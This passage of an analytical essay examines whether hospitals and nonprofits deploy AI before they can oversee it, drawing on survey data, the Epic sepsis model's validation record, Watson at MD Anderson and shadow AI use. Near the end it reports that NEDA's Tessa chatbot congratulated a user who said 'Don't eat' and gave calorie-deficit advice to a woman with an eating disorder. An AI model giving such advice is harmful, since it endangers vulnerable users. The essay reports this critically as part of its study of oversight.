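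*Factors Associated With Hospital Decisions to Purchase Robotic Surgical Systems* (2020) provides evidence against an arms race among 476 California hospitals, which bought 78 systems from 2002 to 2011. The best predictor of a purchase was how much relevant surgery the other hospitals in the market performed, and hospitals in the busiest markets were 12 percentage points more likely to buy. Hospitals in less competitive markets were 2 percentage points more likely to buy, the opposite of what an arms race would produce. The neighbor effect could also come from shared demand, since nearby hospitals serve the same population and a region with many prostate patients gives all of them a reason to buy a robot.

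The fear of losing patients to a neighbor's robot had some basis. *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation* (Horn, Sacarny and Zhou, 2022) found that buying a robot drew prostate cancer patients to a hospital. The total number of patients treated in the market also rose, but by less, so some of the new patients must have come from other hospitals. *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan* also found that surgery increased at hospitals that adopted robots, but its data could not show where the patients came from.

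Most uses of AI are unlikely to attract patients the way surgical robots can. A hospital can advertise a surgical robot, and a patient choosing a surgeon may care about it, but few patients know or ask which sepsis model a hospital runs. The most likely exceptions are tools that patients use themselves, such as an assistant that books appointments.

### Do hospitals with more rivals use more AI?

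Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, tested this with 2025 survey data from about 2,000 American hospitals. They expected hospitals with less competition to use less AI. They measured concentration by squaring each hospital's percentage share of admissions in its region and adding the results. A region with four equal hospitals scores 2,500, which they count as highly concentrated, and a region with twenty equal hospitals scores 500.

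Contrary to Chen and Yan's expectation, hospitals in highly concentrated markets were about as likely as those in competitive ones to use generative AI at all (a difference of 0.2 percentage points, confidence interval −4.9 to 5.2). They were 6.7 points more likely to use it both inside and outside their electronic record system. Belonging to a hospital system mattered far more. It raised the likelihood of using each kind of AI in both settings by 31 to 40 points, which Chen and Yan suggest may be due to shared staff, infrastructure and purchasing.

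This is weak evidence for a local arms race in AI, though the study has gaps. Chen and Yan counted hospitals with the same owner as separate competitors and measured competition only for patients who stay overnight. Bandwagon adoption also does not require local rivals. A hospital's leaders may compare it with famous hospitals far away, and a system's head office may respond to the pressure by setting policy for all its hospitals.

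### What executives tell surveyors

Executives often admit in surveys that they fear falling behind, but the best-known surveys come from companies that sell AI. IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025) reports on 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and 24 industries. It found that 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only 37% said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

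Together, these answers imply that at least 27% of the executives invest out of fear even though they don't think speed matters more than being right. Those executives resemble the hospitals in the cascade, which buy against their own judgment. But the 64% figure refers to "some technologies", so it doesn't measure AI purchases. Investing before the value is clear can also be reasonable, because a small pilot is often the only way to find out the value.

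The executives said that 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return. IBM did not report whether initiatives started out of fear of falling behind did worse than the rest, though this figure often appears beside the 64% as if one explained the other. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, encouraged the same fear in the publication's foreword, writing that leaders who aren't using AI and their own data "are making a conscious business decision not to compete".

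ABBYY, which sells document-processing software, surveyed health care, financial services and other industries. *FOMO Drives AI Investment in Healthcare, Despite Trust Concerns* (Pennic, 2024) reports that 57% of health care providers worried that their organization would fall behind without AI, and 52% of health care leaders named efficiency and better patient service as main reasons to invest. The figures don't establish the headline's claim that fear drives investment, since a hospital director can worry about falling behind and still buy a tool to save nurses an hour a day. Pennic also gives no sample size and doesn't describe how ABBYY chose its respondents.

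IBM's *AI Investment in UKI is set to surge 67% by 2028* (2026) reports that 83% of the technology executives surveyed agreed that AI adoption was already outpacing their capacity to govern it, and 75% said their chief executive had ordered a transformation. The survey covered 2,000 people worldwide, but the announcement concentrates on the 130 in Britain and Ireland and doesn't make clear which group the 83% describes. Even if those 130 were a random sample, a figure of 75% would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

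IBM's published results don't show that it asked the executives why their chief executive had given the order. The order could have come from fear of rivals, a plan to cut costs, or a good idea. IBM sells both AI and tools for governing it, so it profits when organizations hurry to adopt AI and when they worry about that hurry.

The surveys are good evidence that fear of falling behind is common among executives, but they cannot show how many purchases it caused or how many of those purchases were premature.

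### Staff shortages, money and software updates

Hospitals have other reasons to buy AI, and some fit the pattern of adoption better than fear does. The first is a staff shortage. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) covers a survey of 120 American health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights. The share using at least one AI application rose from 59% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, which the firm's chief executive attributed to workforce constraints and financial pressure.

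The kind of AI that hospitals buy supports this explanation. One of the fastest-spreading tools listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* links its quick adoption to the time and effort it saves clinicians. A hospital whose doctors spend their evenings typing notes has a reason to buy such a tool even if no other hospital has one.

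Money also affects which hospitals adopt AI. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) found more AI in large hospitals and in metropolitan areas, the same pattern as for the business internet and electronic medical records. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* found that hospitals owned by private equity firms were 24.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than other for-profit hospitals, but no more likely than nonprofit ones, which fits the idea that access to capital determines which hospitals buy AI. Hospitals in the weakest position adopt AI least, which is evidence against fear as the main cause, since they should feel it most. But they may be just as afraid and unable to pay.

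Budget cuts can make a hospital either less or more likely to buy AI. A hospital that loses income has less to spend, but it may also be more willing to believe a promise of savings and less able to pay to test that promise.

*AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* studied 3,092 hospitals and found that the ones using AI were clustered geographically. Hospitals may be imitating their neighbors, but the clustering could also arise because neighboring hospitals have the same owner or buy from the same vendor.

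The vendor may be the strongest rival explanation to fear of falling behind. Many hospitals get generative AI as a feature of the record system they already have, and adoption differs widely by vendor. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their record system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year. If all those plans had succeeded, the share in 2025 would have been about 56%, but it was about 70% according to Chen and Yan's figures.

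The two surveys are not perfectly comparable, because Everson and colleagues weighted their responses to represent all hospitals and Chen and Yan did not. But the gap suggests that many hospitals adopted generative AI within a year of having no plan to do so. They may have adopted it because other hospitals did. A vendor could also have caused the jump by adding the feature to an update and making it easy to switch on. In that case the hospital need not have feared falling behind, though the vendor may have feared falling behind its rivals. In public agencies, orders from above, such as federal mandates to use AI, can replace the leaders' judgment altogether.

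An organization can also buy a tool that its staff ignore. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people with experience of AI in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, which distinguishes an organization's decision to buy a tool from a worker's decision to consult it. The interviewees cared about flaws in the AI, their own liability and the effects on the people they served. If fear leads a hospital to buy a diagnostic tool that its doctors never open, the hospital has wasted money but hasn't put patients at risk. Someone counting purchases would count this hospital the same as one whose doctors follow the tool every day.

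These explanations often work together. A hospital that is short of nurses will listen more closely to a speaker who says AI is the only way to survive, and the speaker may turn its general interest into a purchase that quarter. The hospital's actions after the purchase give some indication of which motive was stronger. A hospital that bought a note-writing tool to save time will probably count the hours saved, while one that bought it to have something to show its board has less reason to measure anything.

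### How to test the effect of the warning

To show that disruption rhetoric itself causes premature adoption, researchers would have to separate its effect from everything else that makes AI attractive. They could run an experiment with the leaders of several hundred hospitals or charities. Half would get a briefing on a type of AI tool, and the other half would get a briefing that adds a warning that late adopters will be left behind. Both briefings would have to give the same facts about the tool, or the researchers could not tell whether the warning or the information made the difference.

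A year later the researchers would check which organizations had put such a tool into consequential use, and whether they had first tested it on their own patients or clients. If 20% of unwarned organizations had used a tool without testing it, and the warning raised this to 30%, the experiment would need about 290 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is large but possible. Asking executives what they would do hypothetically would be much cheaper, but their answers would be a weak guide to what they actually buy.

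Researchers could also use past events. For example, they could compare hospitals whose leaders attended a conference where speakers warned about falling behind with similar hospitals whose leaders did not. If both groups had been adopting AI at the same rate beforehand, a jump in adoption afterward among the first group would suggest that the conference mattered. It would not prove that the warning caused the jump, since conferences also have salespeople, demonstrations and discounts.

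Business cases, board minutes and tender documents written before the purchase would help to identify the motive, because they record the reasons an organization gave at the time. Public agencies often have to release them on request. A business case that repeatedly mentions competitors but has no plan for measuring errors would be good evidence of bandwagon pressure. Finding no such language would prove less, because a leader who is afraid of seeming behind the times is unlikely to put that in the minutes.

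Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's model suggests another test. A hospital that judges tools on the evidence should become less interested when earlier buyers publish poor results. Under strong bandwagon pressure, the number of earlier buyers would matter more than their results. Researchers could look for a tool with disappointing published results and see whether hospitals kept buying it, and whether those with more peers already using it were the most likely to.

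The results could show that the warning about falling behind works as its advocates hope, with leaders who heard it adopting AI sooner and testing it just as carefully. But if those leaders bought AI no more often and skipped the testing, a count of purchases would not show the harm.

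## Are hospitals deploying AI before they can oversee it?

American hospitals report which AI they use and whether they test it. Every year the American Hospital Association sends an information technology survey to the chief executive of each US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the subject fill it in. ASTP/ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, funds the survey and published an analysis of the answers on predictive AI in September 2025.

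### What hospitals report

The office counted predictive AI that works through a hospital's electronic record system, then calculated how many hospitals with such models had tested them on data from their own hospital or health system.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive AI | 66% | 71% |
| Users that tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Users that tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
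| Users that monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

An accuracy test might measure the share of sepsis cases a model detects, and a bias test might compare its false alarm rates for patients of different races.

Testing therefore grew faster than adoption, which is some evidence against the claim that hospitals are adopting AI without checking it. But the response rate was 58% in 2023 and only 51% in 2024, when 2,253 hospitals took part. ASTP/ONC weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and location between hospitals that replied and those that didn't. This can't correct for a hospital's reluctance to answer questions about tests it never ran, so the true shares of hospitals testing their AI may be lower.

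The answers also leave out much of what oversight requires. Hospitals did not have to report whether they tested a model before staff began relying on it, what they found, whether they fixed a model that was failing, or whether anyone could switch it off.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy tests, 18% about monitoring and 21% about bias. These hospitals may have run tests, but the results are unlikely to get a bad model switched off if the person who knows most about the hospital's technology has never heard of them.

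In Everson and colleagues' study of the 2024 survey, 47% of hospitals with predictive models reported testing all or most of them for accuracy and bias and also monitoring them after launch. Another 33% reported doing none of these local checks for most of their models.

The American Hospital Association presented the same survey more favorably. Its *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* reports that 82% of users evaluated their models for accuracy, a figure that includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The article also calls predictive AI "table stakes", warns executives that "competitive pressure is rising" and says the viability gap is growing for hospitals that lag. The survey covers adoption and testing but not hospitals' finances, so it can't support the claim about viability. The association's first recommendation, however, is to set up an oversight group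 early.

### Who adopts and who checks

The national averages hide a large gap between hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system and those that stand alone. These are the 2024 figures, with the last three columns covering only hospitals that use predictive AI:

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests most models for accuracy | Tests most for bias | Monitors most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
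| Part of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Customer of the leading record vendor, Epic | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Between 2023 and 2024, testing of AI models became more common at hospitals in health systems but changed little at independent hospitals. The share of system hospitals testing most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independents fell from 44% to 41%. For bias, the share rose from 46% to 62% at system hospitals and from 30% to 31% at independents.

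Roughly equal shares of system and independent hospitals run predictive AI that is mostly untested for accuracy. If 86% of system hospitals use predictive AI and 24% of those have not tested most of it, then about 21% of all system hospitals run mostly untested models. For independent hospitals, the corresponding figures are 37% and 59%, which gives about 22%. A patient at an independent hospital is less likely to encounter a predictive model, but if there is one, it is more likely to be untested.

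The figures for hospitals in chains may also overstate how well they test AI models. A rural hospital can count a model as tested if the head office tested it on data from the whole chain, most of which may come from a big city hospital with different patients.

A Health Affairs study by Paige Nong and co-authors found similar results using the 2023 survey. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of hospitals using these tools tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, and that well-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test. Nong explains that hospitals with less money buy models "off the shelf", which may be suited to patients quite unlike their own. These hospitals therefore have the most reason to test models locally but are the least equipped to do so.

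Nong and her co-authors also found that hospitals tested models less when they used them for billing or outpatient follow-up than when they used them to predict inpatients' risks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, they suggest that hospitals may wrongly think of administrative tools as low-risk. For example, a clinic may double-book a slot because a model predicts that a patient will miss the appointment. If the model is wrong, both patients wait or one goes home. Administrative uses are also growing fastest. ASTP/ONC found that the share of predictive AI users applying it to billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, and to scheduling from 51% to 67%.

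### Generative AI

By 2025 more hospitals were using generative AI than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* puts use of generative AI at 77% and predictive AI at 69%, based on that year's survey, which had a 55% response rate. The 69% does not mean that use of predictive AI declined from ASTP/ONC's figure of 71%, because the researchers counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while ASTP/ONC left them out.

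The most common use was drafting notes from appointments, at 73% of hospitals. Hospitals also used AI to write discharge summaries for patients (34%), summarize patient records for nurse handovers (33%), and run chatbots for patients (32%). A summary that leaves out an allergy can do as much harm as a missed alert, and summaries are harder to test because text is more difficult to score than a yes-or-no prediction.

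The researchers report how many hospitals use these tools but not how many test them. The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) asks hospitals what share of their generative tools they have evaluated for accuracy and bias and monitored after launch. It also asks about AI agents that complete tasks on their own, such as scheduling. The answers will show whether testing has kept up with adoption, which more than doubled in a year.

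The best clue for now comes from Everson and colleagues, who compared how hospitals checked their predictive AI in 2024 with their use of and plans for generative AI. Of the hospitals that ran only one kind of check on most of their predictive models, 61% were already using generative AI. Of those that ran all three kinds, 40% were using it and another 40% planned to within a year. After adjustment for size, vendor and other differences, hospitals that ran all three were 12 percentage points less likely than those that ran one to be already using generative AI rather than planning to start within a year.

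The findings suggest that hospitals that check their models thoroughly tend to adopt generative AI about a year later, but do not refuse it. The study looked at hospitals at a single point in time, so it can't show that the checking caused the delay. Hospitals that carried out none of the checks on most of their models were the slowest to adopt. More than half of them had no plan to start within a year, but 28% were already using generative AI.

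### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Treatment works best when it starts early. In 2018 Epic, which supplies record software to about half of American hospitals, released a model that gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passed a threshold the hospital had set, the system could alert the staff.

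Hospitals had good reasons to want a sepsis screening tool. Guidelines strongly recommend screening patients, and the federal government judges hospitals partly on how they handle sepsis. The model also came with software the hospitals already had. The published studies give no evidence that leaders worried about falling behind, though some may have.

Epic's sepsis model was only lightly checked at launch. Epic told customers that it had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. By 2021, 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model, and no independent team had published a test of it.

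*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about 840 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

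The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that the model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. A later Michigan study supported this. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

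According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, as Epic said, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Raising the threshold would not change the model's score of 0.63, which measures how well it ranks patients across all possible thresholds. The threshold Michigan used was within the range Epic had suggested. Epic's point about tuning is fairer, but it implies that the model was not ready to use as delivered.

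Other hospitals had mixed results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model covering more than 900,000 patients and got an average of 0.65. Within one group of nine hospitals, the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

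*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) reports that a trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland linked Epic's warning system to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes, without an increase in harmful treatment. The trial took place in an emergency department, where both pharmacists and the treating clinicians received the warnings. A mediocre model can still help if it prompts staff to treat patients who would otherwise wait.

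The University of Michigan also showed that a hospital can stop a model. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, it paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. It had staff who noticed the problem, a way for them to report it and somebody with the authority to act.

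Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. When the new version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the old version's rate.

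The newer model still raises many false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that it scored 0.86 when evaluated once per hospital stay but only 0.62 when evaluated on every prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Nobody has established whether it reduces deaths.

In August 2025, nearly three years after the better version came out and four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the original. Some may have had reasons, such as the cost of retraining staff or a workflow that compensated for the model's faults. But when a hospital keeps a model with this record without having tested it locally, the problem is no longer premature adoption but a failure to monitor, which is the part of oversight that was supposed to come later.

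Hospitals that launched the original model on Epic's figures alone adopted it prematurely. The evidence doesn't link their decision to the fear-of-obsolescence argument. Concern about sepsis, federal quality measures and the convenience of a feature already in their software are enough to explain it.

### Watson at MD Anderson

The best-known failure of AI in a hospital began in 2012, when the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started working with IBM on software to advise cancer doctors. They based it on Watson, the system that had beaten two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! the year before. The software was meant to read a patient's records and suggest treatments, so that doctors elsewhere could draw on the center's expertise.

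In a report made public in early 2017, University of Texas auditors found that MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent about $62 million on an AI adviser for cancer treatment. The project had bypassed the usual procedures for buying and approving technology, and doctors were not using the adviser to treat patients. By then MD Anderson had switched to Epic's record software, which the adviser did not work with. The auditors took no position on whether the underlying science was sound.

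The center said it wanted to spread its knowledge of cancer. It may also have feared falling behind, but the audit did not try to establish motives. The checks that the center skipped were mostly financial. It tested the adviser in pilots that never led to routine use, so the failure cost money but caused no known harm to patients. Because doctors never relied on the adviser to treat patients, this was not premature adoption.

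Critics of AI in medicine cite Watson far more often than software updates, yet the sepsis model reached many more patients. A $62 million custom project attracts auditors and reporters, and doctors have to accept it before it can affect patients. A feature in the record system can start sending alerts once a hospital switches it on, and the hospital's board may never review its running costs.

### What it takes to test and monitor a model

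Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own population and workflow. For Epic's sepsis model, the hospital first has to decide what counts as sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as septic if signs of organ damage appeared close in time to a suspected infection, which they identified from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Someone has to extract these data from the records of thousands of patients, and a doctor should check that the definition makes sense.

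Next, the hospital runs the model and records its scores without showing them to staff. Analysts then discard every score recorded after the patient met the definition of sepsis, since a late warning is no use. They also look for patients the model can't score. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan this applied to 30% of patients with sepsis.

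The hospital then chooses a threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to set the newer model's threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The hospital must also work out whether its staff can respond to the alerts. In the 2026 study, hospitals would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

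After launch, the hospital has to repeat much of this because its patients and practices change. It needs a named person who can pause the model and a quick way for nurses to report problems with it. The editorial accompanying the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems should employ data scientists for such work, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. It also warned that more complex models could make local testing infeasible, which would leave more of the responsibility with developers.

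Testing after launch is also harder than testing before it. Once a model is live, its alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to help identify sepsis. The model can then look more accurate than it is, because its alerts helped create the cases it is counted as detecting. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study and say they would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A leader who adopts now and builds oversight later will probably face the same difficulties.

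Some vendors' claims hold up. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting when a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79 in outside tests, close to the company's own figure of 0.80. But Epic's model for predicting missed appointments scored 0.62, against the 0.77 the company reported. Before testing, a hospital could not tell which claim to trust.

### Large systems

Most large hospital systems have the staff, data and authority to oversee AI. Their hospitals test more of their models than they did in 2023, and several systems have published results that reflected poorly on their own vendor. But 38% of system hospitals that use predictive AI do not test most of their models for bias, and the same share do not monitor most of them after launch. So large systems sometimes deploy AI before overseeing it, mainly because they haven't applied that capacity to every tool.

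Generative AI could widen the gap between deployment and oversight. A health system that spent years learning to test risk scores now has to evaluate summaries, draft messages and chatbots, and it has more tools to review. Hospitals using AI reported an average of about nine uses each in 2025.

### Small hospitals

Most small independent hospitals that use predictive AI are deploying it before they can oversee it, since 59% of independent hospitals using it have not tested most of their models for accuracy. Hiring an analyst would not fully solve the problem, because a small hospital has too few patients to test a model reliably.

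Suppose a rural hospital admits 800 patients a year and 3% of them, or 24, develop sepsis. If the model caught 60% of those cases, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would require about 370 cases, or 15 years of admissions. MetroHealth had 1,850 cases from little more than a year of patients. Testing for bias is harder still, because it splits the 24 cases into smaller groups.

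Small hospitals would have to pool their data or rely on results from similar hospitals to evaluate AI models. Nigam Shah of Stanford argues in *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (Stanford HAI) that hospitals should insist on shareable procedures for training and evaluating models locally. With shared procedures, a small hospital would not have to design its own test, but it would still need enough cases to run one.

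National guidance fills some of the gaps in hospitals' oversight of AI. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations advise hospitals to set up a governance structure, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The Joint Commission also announced plans for a voluntary certification.

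The guidance gives hospitals procedures, but not analysts or patient data. It may help a quality manager who wants to delay a purchase. A certificate could confirm that a small hospital has a committee and a monitoring plan, but the committee would still be reviewing 24 cases a year. Because the guidance is voluntary, the hospitals least able to follow it can ignore it.

Until recently, many small hospitals avoided the problem by not adopting AI, but that protection is weakening. In the 2025 survey, critical access hospitals, a federal category for small and mostly remote hospitals, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjusting for other differences. There was no significant gap for generative AI. The researchers think this is because note-writing and similar tools seem less risky and don't need data to be as orderly. They are probably right about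 the notes, but a hospital that has never tested a model is poorly prepared to judge when a tool has moved from paperwork to patient care.

### Use that no hospital approved

Hospital surveys can only count AI that the person answering knows about, so they can miss shadow AI, the use of tools that the organization has not reviewed. For example, a doctor might paste a patient's history into a public chatbot to get a second opinion.

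In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians used AI, more than double the share in 2023. Health systems have moved more slowly. HIT Consultant (2026) reports a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and only 2% ran it across the whole organization. The two surveys suggest that many doctors are not waiting for their employers to adopt AI, but they don't measure the gap precisely, because many doctors work outside large systems and many of those who use AI do so with an approved tool.

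A 2026 survey by the polling firm Ipsos and Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical software, found that 48% of clinicians use generative AI daily, while 27% report that their organization has a published policy on it. If both figures describe the same group, at least 21% of clinicians use generative AI daily without knowing of a published policy. Some of their employers may have a policy that nobody has read, which would protect patients no better than having none. Wolters Kluwer has an interest in making the problem look large, because it benefits if hospitals replace public chatbots with products they pay for.

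Most unapproved use of AI in hospitals has little to do with fear of obsolescence. A tired doctor may use a chatbot to draft a letter to finish work sooner, without hospital leaders having made any decision about it. Some of these tools may also be very good. A strong model used by a doctor who checks its answers could be safer than an approved but outdated product.

When staff use an unapproved AI tool that the hospital doesn't know about, the hospital has no way to oversee it. The hospital can't test the tool on its own patients, notice a pattern of errors or switch it off, and may learn of a mistake only if a patient is harmed and someone asks how the decision was made. Staff may also give patient data to a company that has no agreement with the hospital to protect it.

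Delaying the purchase of a chatbot does not help as delaying a sepsis model might, because staff may choose their own chatbots in the meantime. A ban would be hard to enforce on personal phones. A hospital could instead ask staff anonymously which chatbots they use and why, then review a tool for the most common tasks before offering it. It would have reason to do this quickly for low-risk uses.

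## Are nonprofits deploying AI before they can oversee it?

Nonprofit staff also bring their own chatbots to work, and their employers usually have fewer people who could review these tools. According to TechSoup and Tapp Network's *The State of AI in Nonprofits* (2025), 43% of organizations leave decisions about IT and AI to a single staff member. Few of these organizations are likely to employ an analyst who can test a model before launch.

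Outsiders are unlikely to test nonprofits' AI for them. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service and state attorneys general monitor how charities raise and spend money, but they don't normally review the software behind an advice line. Clients have little influence either, because donors and foundations fund the services and many clients have nowhere else to go. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* quotes a volunteer who said that many people who contacted her helpline had "no other outlet to talk with anybody".

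### The helpline and the chatbot

That helpline belonged to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had run it for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and more of them came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. The five or six paid staff and their volunteers couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. On March 31, 2023, NEDA told the staff it would lay them off in June. It told volunteers it would "begin to pivot" to an automated chatbot called Tessa. NEDA closed the helpline in May.

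Tessa had a better scientific record than most chatbots. A team co-led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, had built it with NEDA funding to deliver a course on body image. It could only choose among replies the researchers had written. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomized trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Concerns about weight and shape fell more among women who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list, but the difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months. Chatbot users also had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder.

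Researchers had to correct the scripts of Tessa, an eating disorder prevention chatbot, many times. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that they read up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users over six months. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, she answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated her. After many fixes, the team found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments it reviewed from March 2020 onward. It still recommended regular review of a "finalized" chatbot, because any later change could introduce new problems.

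Tessa's designers had also built it for a different group from the people who contacted the helpline. Their screening excluded women who already had an eating disorder and told them how to reach NEDA's helpline. NEDA was therefore closing the service to which the designers had referred these women. In June 2023 NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa had been separate, and that NEDA had not meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection.

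By then Tessa was no longer the program the researchers had tested. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it for NEDA free of charge, had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA asked what they did. In the spring of 2023, Fitzsimmons-Craft was still telling reporters that Tessa couldn't "go off the rails".

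One warning had come in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders charity reported that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said the advice came from the prewritten scripts, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also described a problem with the generative feature in early 2023, though Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

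In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had suffered from an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. On May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots, NEDA took Tessa offline.

NEDA could therefore stop the chatbot quickly, but it had not tested the version in use, and it learned of the two best-documented problems from outsiders. Press reports do not identify anyone injured by the advice, though people who followed it may never have complained. Switching Tessa off did not help the people who had relied on the helpline.

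The AI algorithm in Tessa only judged whether a user's message was positive or negative, so it could not have composed dieting advice. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it always contained this algorithm, and cites the chatbot's early inappropriate replies as evidence. But those replies came from prewritten scripts, and Chan and colleagues used the algorithm to correct them.

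### Why NEDA replaced its helpline

The timing suggests a labor dispute. Helpline staff notified NEDA on March 27 that they had formed a union, and four days later they learned they were losing their jobs. NEDA denied any connection. A charity is unlikely to plan the closure of a 20-year-old service in four days, but its managers may have known about the union drive well before the vote, so the dates alone don't show whether the two were connected.

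NEDA's managers cited legal risk and demand as their reasons for closing the helpline. They told volunteers that new duties to report self-harm and child abuse had raised insurance premiums, and that NEDA was not a crisis line. These are plausible reasons to close a service that relied on volunteers without crisis training, but they don't explain why a body image course would be a suitable replacement.

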